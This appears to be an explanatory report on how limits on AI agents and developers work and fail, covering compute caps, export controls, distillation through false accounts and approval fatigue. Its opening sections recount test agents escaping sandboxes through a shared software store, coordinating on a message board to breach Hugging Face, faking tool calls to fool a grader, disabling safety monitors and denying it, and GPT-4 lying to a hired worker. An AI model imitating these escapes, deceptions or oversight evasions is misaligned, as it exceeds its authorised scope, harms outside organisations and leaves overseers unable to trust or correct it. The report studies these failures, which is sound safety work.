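In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded.

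OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, with technical barriers that prevented open access to the internet or to each other. The instructions also told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail, but no barrier enforced this rule. As in AISI's tests, the cyber classifiers were off, and so were other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

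The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared internal store. They found that they could use the store to leave messages for one another and, later, to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

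OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority ever used the board. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in.

The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. They also took over a program run by a cloud company's customer and used it as a relay. With these and some flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Each agent had permission to install software packages, but together they gained control of part of another company's servers.

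OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the shared store since May, when one wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop it. In early July they found that agents had taken control of the store, so they replaced it, wiped the messages and blocked the route the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and linked it to Hugging Face the following day.

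Budgets for individual agents did little to limit the group. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then set up projects with hundreds of agents. It also had others recruit agents that had almost used up their budgets, for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances. As with the dinner agent's subagents, each agent could stay within its own budget while the work continued far beyond that budget.

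### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers instead of doing the task. According to METR, most of them seem to have been trying to learn how the grading worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks, so they didn't need to steal it. But they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw.

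METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
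| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two rows overlap, so OpenAI's reading is still possible. METR's staff also had no time to check the classifications carefully, and the tool they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they don't rule out that it did.

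The agents expected a grader to check how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. They could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. They mistook a soft limit for a hard one, which led them to put their effort into deceiving whatever would enforce the rule rather than into obeying it. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contain tool calls that agents had faked as small trials of a way to fool the grader. Faked calls could also fool a harness that relies on such records to decide whether an agent has kept to its limits.

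Many of the agents identified the boundary in their written reasoning. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few agents held back. One declined to join. Another found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but complied when a third agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR concludes that such scruples rarely limited what the agents did. It found no agent that tried to alert a human.

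OpenAI's findings fit the idea that training can teach agents to treat refusals as problems to solve. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time directly and received a positive reward. Such probing became more common during the training run.

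Agents that were allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board. A smaller token budget can therefore make an agent less likely to leave its scope, although that isn't what the budget is for. A smaller budget may also cause the agent to fail at hard tasks that it could have finished honestly.

### Incidents after the attack

On 18 August OpenAI announced better security for its sandboxes. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one of its agents got out again on 20 September. The agent was working on an information-search task and wasn't supposed to have internet access. It found that a basic network service was still available and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had enforced this limit, but the barrier had a gap. An alert came within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than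 in July, but an agent can do a lot in that time. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models.

Anthropic's agents also left their test environments. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during security tests since April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which makes it harder to say how much of this was disobedience. An agent told to attack whatever it finds on a network can do serious damage without knowingly crossing a boundary if it has no sign that the network is real.

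SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, in which outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it, and some employees had known of it for weeks.

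OpenAI has since published reports on individual incidents. It released the first six in September under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and four more in October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of those four critical but had taken months to discover them. The known incidents are therefore a minimum, and companies that look harder will seem to have more.

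In the most recent cases, in early October, two OpenAI agents disabled or removed safety monitoring during ordinary coding work inside the company, and one then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI hasn't determined whether they were evading oversight or following other instructions too zealously. Their behavior is harder to blame on an artificial task than it would be in a hacking test.

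### People as intermediaries

A limit on an agent's tools usually covers software, but an agent that can send messages can also ask people to do things. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example. Before GPT-4's release, outside testers had it try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was, claimed to have a vision impairment, and got the solution. A researcher operated the web browser for it, so the model was far from acting alone, but the CAPTCHA still failed because it checked only that a human had solved the puzzle, not whom the human was working for.

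Hiring people has since become easier for agents. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands in the physical world. A harness can control this fairly well if the agent has to pay, because the fees count toward a spending cap. The harness can also require a person to approve every booking.

Persuasion is harder to limit because it costs almost nothing. The agent that pressed the software maintainer didn't offer him money, so a spending cap would not have affected it. How much an agent can do through strangers depends on how they respond, just as agent A's authority depended on what agent B did with its requests.

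People can also be safer intermediaries than software. A program that accepts any valid request will accept one from an agent, whereas the maintainer looked at the code and refused it. This protection is unreliable, since an agent that can write to 1,000 people can succeed if just one of them is careless. AISI notes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

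### Weak barriers or resourceful agents?

One reading of these cases is that the developers and testers built their limits badly. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that AISI had left the internet open and switched off the filters. Much in the other cases supports this reading. OpenAI had thousands of agents share one software store, and let a run continue after an alert. Anthropic misconfigured its tests. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve.

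The other reading is that capable agents will find whatever gap remains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of controls around a model as an extra layer of defence. But he says that if models get round their restrictions to finish a task whenever they can, that is "the most classic alignment failure of all". OpenAI's experience supports this reading. After OpenAI closed one route in early July, its agents found another within about a day of restarting. An agent also got out in September, after the company had improved its sandboxes in August.

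The evidence suggests that whether an agent stays in scope depends partly on the model and partly on its surroundings. In AISI's test, every model had the same open internet access, but Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten runs that left the scope, and five other models produced none. Weak barriers alone can't explain that difference, although the other models may have been less able to attack anyone rather than more obedient. OpenAI's test of its production safeguards varied the surroundings instead, and compromises became far rarer. That improvement came partly from standing instructions, a soft limit, so telling an agent what it may do can still help a good deal. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

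A barrier that is good enough for one agent may be inadequate for thousands. Suppose any one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in the barrier. If 20,000 agents work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or about 86%. If the agents can communicate, that one can tell the rest. Something similar happened on 11 July, when a single agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and hundreds followed. Isolating agents from one another is therefore as important as isolating them from the internet.

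Developers can close gaps in their own sandboxes but not in every customer's. This may be one reason to withhold a model that doesn't reliably stay within its scope, even if the developer can contain it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A customer who gave such a model an email account and a payment card would be relying on whatever barriers they had built.

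## Do caps on computing power and model access constrain AI developers?

Governments can also set limits on the companies that build AI models. Most proposals restrict training compute, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Governments also restrict who may buy the chips, and AI companies restrict who may use their models.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

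The European Union's AI Act sets the best-known compute threshold in AI law. Companies may train models of any size, but using more than 10²⁵ FLOP brings extra duties. Such duties include testing the model's capabilities, reporting to regulators and monitoring incidents, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump later revoked, set a similar threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

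Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds as one tool among many. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been trained with the most compute, so a regulator looking for new dangers should start with those models.

A compute threshold can be crude if it only decides which models to examine. A harmless model above the threshold undergoes some unnecessary testing, and regulators may have another way to reach a dangerous model below it. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes a hypothetical company that trains a large model and then uses it to train a smaller one, which is nearly as capable but stays below 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act still lets regulators classify the smaller model as high-impact based on benchmarks.

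The threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Regulators may not have the staff to supervise so many, which gives them a reason to raise the threshold.

### Proposals for a real cap

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight later proposals for international agreements. Four of them specify thresholds above which training would be banned, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably already passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The lowest threshold would stop companies from training new models as large as the ones they already sell,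 while the highest would let them use up to about ten times as much compute as they do now.

The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that nobody is on track to make superintelligent AI safe. Under their draft, people could go on using existing models, but a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the following limits.

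| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility | Forbidden |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do 989 trillion operations a second, so a developer who obeyed the limit of sixteen chips would have to run them at full speed for two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

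Scher and colleagues chose low compute caps because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. They also want the coalition to act before such a model exists. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive.

Two of the other proposals begin their bans at 10²⁷ FLOP and also cap processing speed, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and the other at 10²⁰. The higher cap is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Unlike a cap on training, a speed cap can also restrain a model already in use. The proposal with the higher speed cap relies on licences for developers, official approval before large training runs, a register of chip locations, and switches that can disable chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list no measures in it for finding hidden chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes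 several, such as satellite surveillance, electricity records and protection for whistleblowers.

### Is compute the right thing to count?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that current compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Better data and better training methods can make up for less compute, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also points out that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations instead of some other number.

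Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, she notes that Aya 23 8B, a 2024 model, easily outperforms the older BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But developers can train a small model on far more text than a large one, so fewer parameters don't always mean less compute.

Hooker also complains that the rules don't say exactly how to count FLOP, which leaves loopholes. This problem is easier to fix. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts the operations a developer performs or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

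Hooker would replace the fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts every year to catch a certain percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. This would suit a testing requirement, because it would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But the threshold wouldn't work as a cap, because it would rise tenfold if every developer used ten times as much compute.

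*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts compute as a rough sign of what a model can do, but argues that such an imperfect measure shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. This objection applies directly to caps. In defense of caps, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the alternatives also have serious gaps. Aviation regulators can estimate risks from past accidents, but advanced AI has no comparable record, and tests for dangerous capabilities can miss failures that nobody thought to test for.

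This argument is more persuasive the worse one expects those failures to be. A low cap will certainly forbid some harmless and useful models. That is a large loss to accept for avoiding ordinary harms, which regulators can deal with after they occur, but a small one if the alternative is a real chance of human extinction.

### How fast a fixed cap erodes

Even a well-chosen cap gets weaker as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a fixed cap *L* allows models that would once have needed *L* × *g*ᵗ. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall to *L* / *g*ᵗ. The table applies this to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP after three years.

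| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute the same models once needed | Cap that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times the cap | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 27 times the cap | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 216 times the cap | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10 times | 1,000 times the cap | 10²² |
| 60 times | 216,000 times the cap | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found gains of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but it calls this method quite unreliable.

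*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects some narrower estimates that agree more closely. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. For image recognition, it halved every nine months. A third estimate, based on the price of running openly available models, puts the gain at 3.22 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Over three years, that interval compounds to a gain of between about 4 and 300 times, so treaty negotiators could hardly set a schedule for lowering the cap in advance.

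Training efficiency may also improve more slowly for small runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the main improvements helped large runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years, but the gain could be only 20-fold for runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP. This suggests that a low cap might lose its effect more slowly than a high one. But even the lowest proposed cap is 100 million times larger than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the difference may not help much in practice.

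Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap on compute must be paired with a ban on some research. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. A single breakthrough could also weaken the cap without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A completely different kind of AI might also need far fewer chips.

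They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it would be feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check whether medium-sized training runs used any methods that weren't on an approved list. But deciding which research to restrict would be much harder than counting operations, because a relevant advance, such as a faster way to multiply matrices, might come from a mathematician who isn't working on AI.

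A fixed cap on training compute would still slow developers down as efficiency gains eroded it, unless they found something else to replace the missing compute. The training compute of the largest models has been growing by about 5 times a year. If efficiency also triples each year, the effective compute of developers without a cap grows 15 times a year (5 × 3), or 3,375 times over three years. Developers held at the cap would gain only 27 times over the same period, all from efficiency.

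### More computing at the time of use

One replacement is to spend more computing on each question after training has finished. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much this helps:

log₁₀ *E* = log₁₀ *T* + 0.7 × log₁₀ *m*.

*T* is the model's training compute, *m* is how many times the usual computing it uses on a question, and *E* is the training compute that would have given the same performance. By this rule, using ten times the computing per question improves performance about as much as using five times the training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computing, the result is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs almost like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The research Ord draws on suggests that the factor, 0.7 here, is between 0.5 and 1, which would put *E* between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

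Ord's best evidence is OpenAI's o3 model, which used 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model without its performance levelling off. He thinks a research tool built on o3 may already have outperformed a model given 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary training, while technically staying below that threshold.

This substitute has limits. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and extra computing helps most in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A company that uses 10,000 times more computing on each question can also answer only one ten-thousandth as many questions with the same chips. A training cap would therefore still limit how widely people could use the extra capability, but it would do much less to stop somebody who needed it for only a few tasks, such as designing one weapon.

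Ord considers counting the computing used to run a model towards the threshold, but then the same model could be above or below it depending on how a customer ran it. He suggests a lower threshold instead, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. Later training can improve a model with little compute, typically less than 1% of that used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). This helps explain why the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit for later training.

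### Splitting up the work, and hiding it

A developer could also divide a training run among several sites so that none of them attracts attention. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have made data centres check the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a model it covered. A developer who rented a tenth of that amount from each of ten data centres might have avoided the check at every one.

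Splitting a run this way is technically difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In 2024, Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the usual approximation, this took 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP. The method works, but this run used less than a thousandth of the compute of today's largest runs.

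The counting rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues treats chips in different buildings as one cluster if they work together on a job or if the links between them are faster than 25 gigabits a second. The draft also limits a cluster's total memory, to make it harder to train a large model on many small clusters. Inspectors can apply these rules only to chips they have found.

Small data centres are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot one with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach the lowest and highest proposed caps if every chip ran at full speed. At a more realistic half speed, the times would double.

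| H100s | What the site looks like from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers on a fairly small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or supermarket's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |

Ease of detection is a strong practical argument for a high cap. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within a year takes more than 30,000 H100s, and a site that large is hard to hide. To enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition would have to find nearly every group of 100 chips in the world.

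Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to become unworkable as caps fall. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only about 15%. Intelligence agencies could probably do better. But these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide chips, and a government trying to conceal 10,000 of them might succeed.

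New chips are much easier to control than existing ones. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory, or shut production down if they had to.

### What export controls show

The United States has long limited how much computing power other countries can buy. In 1996 it required a licence to sell China or Russia any computer faster than 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations a second), or 2,000 if the buyer was military. Ordinary business machines soon reached these speeds, and manufacturers asked for looser limits. The government raised the limit repeatedly, reaching 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit.

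As chips get cheaper, more companies would probably run into a cap on the computing power used to train AI and ask the government to raise it. But better training methods reduce the computing power needed, so the cap would have to fall to keep preventing companies from training equally capable models.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that combined fast processing with fast links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the threshold for the restriction. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It also made the H800, a similarly adapted version of the H100. Chinese companies could buy these chips legally until October 2023, when a new rule covered them too.

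The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and then built R1 on V3. R1 did well enough in early 2025 to alarm many people in Washington. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H800's slower links made training somewhat less efficient. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication, which slowed calculation. Chips with faster links also need some processing capacity for communication.

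Other chips reached China through intermediaries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips outside China. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

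Even so, the controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers. In the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the 20.2 million leading chips, or less than 6%, though some of the 3.36 million with other or unknown owners may be in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In a December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek admitted that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributed this to less training compute.

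The controls seem to have affected the best Chinese models much less than the number of chips China has. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and Chinese companies might have been ahead. But China stayed fairly close to the frontier with a small fraction of the world's leading chips, so the substitutes must have been quite good.

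### Learning from a competitor's model

The American models may have been one of those substitutes. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A developer that does it with a competitor's model gets some of the benefit of the competitor's training compute without adding that compute to its own total.

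Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of getting round this restriction by using about 24,000 false accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

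It is harder to check who was behind the accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it hasn't published this evidence. None of the three companies accused had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of Congress. This adds some support to Anthropic's claim, though OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek.

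According to Anthropic, the companies bought access from resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and each account Anthropic banned was replaced by another. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop a customer who can always open another, just as a budget for each agent does little to limit an agent that can start more agents.

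Anthropic doesn't say how much the three companies' models improved as a result. If the average answer was 2,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, whereas leading models train on trillions. Good answers to hard questions are more useful per token than ordinary web pages, so the exchanges could still have helped a lot in the later stages of training, but they couldn't have replaced the rest of it.

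Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. It says people have mistaken Chinese companies' rapid progress for proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress came from distilling American models. It adds that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. Anthropic already supported the controls, so it had a reason to read the evidence this way. But the argument is plausible, because limiting a company's chips works less well if the company can go online and get the outputs of models that run on other people's chips.

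A compute cap could account for distillation by counting the compute used to train the original model toward the copy's total. Regulators would then need to know where a developer's training data came from, and a developer that had used false accounts to collect it would have a strong incentive to hide its source.

AI companies also limit what customers can do with a model. In September 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities, which OpenAI had rated "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI runs the model on servers it controls, so it can refuse a request before any harm occurs. It can also check a small group's identities much more carefully than Anthropic can check millions of ordinary accounts.

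Customers outside the group may still get some of the same help, for example by splitting an attack into requests that each look harmless and sending them from different accounts. No public count exists of how often this works with Astra. The restriction also covers only OpenAI's model, so it can keep these capabilities from the public only until another developer releases a model that has them and doesn't refuse such requests.

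## Why are limits on autonomy loosened?

Whoever runs an AI agent has to decide which actions need a person's approval. This kind of limit takes more effort to maintain than a token cap or a list of tools, because someone has to answer every request. That work gives the people who answer a reason to loosen the rule, and they can often change it themselves.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. The paper describes five levels, named after the user's role, and illustrates each with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

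| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks the user which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable. |
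| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and asks only for things like passwords or a yes to its proposed report format. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off. |

Developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities, because the agent has the same model and tools at every level of autonomy. For example, an agent with many tools can have little autonomy because it keeps asking a person for approval, while one with only a calculator might run all day unsupervised.

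At level 4, the user can list in advance which actions need approval, such as anything that involves a login screen. This is a hard limit if the harness holds those actions until the user responds. If the agent has to judge which actions are important enough to ask about, the limit is soft, and Feng and colleagues warn that agents may struggle to judge this reliably. They add that level 4 isn't always much safer than level 5, since an agent that can make money on its own as soon as a user clicks "approve" poses about the same risk as one that needs no click.

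### What approval costs

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to consider each one. Approving them all takes 100 minutes. Supervising five such agents would take 500 minutes, more than an eight-hour day.

If only one action in ten needs approval, the person spends 10 minutes on approvals and saves 90 minutes, but 180 actions a day go unchecked. The risk depends on which actions the harness selects for approval. If two of the 200 daily actions are harmful and the harness selects 20 at random, the person will see a harmful one about once every five days. If it selects payments, deletions and messages to strangers, 20 approvals might cover both harmful ones.

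The person could also get down to 10 minutes by approving all 200 actions and spending three seconds on each. The records would show that a person had approved every action, but the limit might hardly restrict what the agent does. People call this rubber-stamping, or approval fatigue when it comes from answering too many requests.

### What users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including many in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. According to Blockchain News, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. A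 turn is the work an agent does before it stops and waits for the user.

Many experienced users therefore seem to watch the agent as it works instead of approving each step in advance. This makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo, as they usually are in code. But interrupting the agent doesn't help if it has already sent an email.

The figures don't prove that individual users became more trusting. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. People who used it that much may have wanted automatic approval from the start.

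The longest turns also got longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models aren't the whole explanation. Anthropic's staff did have some reason to trust the agent more. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that between August and December the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But an agent that finishes more hard tasks won't necessarily stay within its scope.

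It's harder to tell how carefully people read the requests they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of requests. That could mean that they barely look, or that 93% of the requests are fine. Someone who gets 200 requests a day and refuses 7% of them still stops 14 actions. To measure approval fatigue, researchers could plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many users approve them. Feng and colleagues also worry that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user and gradually win approval for riskier actions.

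Professional reviewers also let problems through. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), monitoring software flagged some of the company's training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them.

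### When a good record justifies fewer checks

People seldom ask to loosen a limit that doesn't get in their way. Congress doubled its cap on troops in Colombia after the old cap forced the United States to cancel some of its work there. A request to loosen a limit can therefore be a sign that the limit is working. Loosening it is justified if there is good evidence that the agent is reliable, or if another safeguard now protects against the same danger. It is a failure if the danger remains and people have only grown tired of the restriction.

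Suppose a careful reviewer checks all 200 of an agent's actions every day for 30 days and finds nothing harmful. If each action independently has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of finding no harmful actions among the 6,000 is (1 − *p*)^6,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0005, so the true rate is probably no higher than one in 2,000. At 200 actions a day, that could still mean a harmful action every ten days.

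A month like this is a good reason to stop requiring approval for edits that anyone can undo, but not for actions that could destroy a company's records. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would have noticed any harm. A reviewer who spends three seconds on each approval could miss harm that happens every day, and the agent would still have a clean record.

The record also becomes less relevant when the agent or its work changes. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new model, tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

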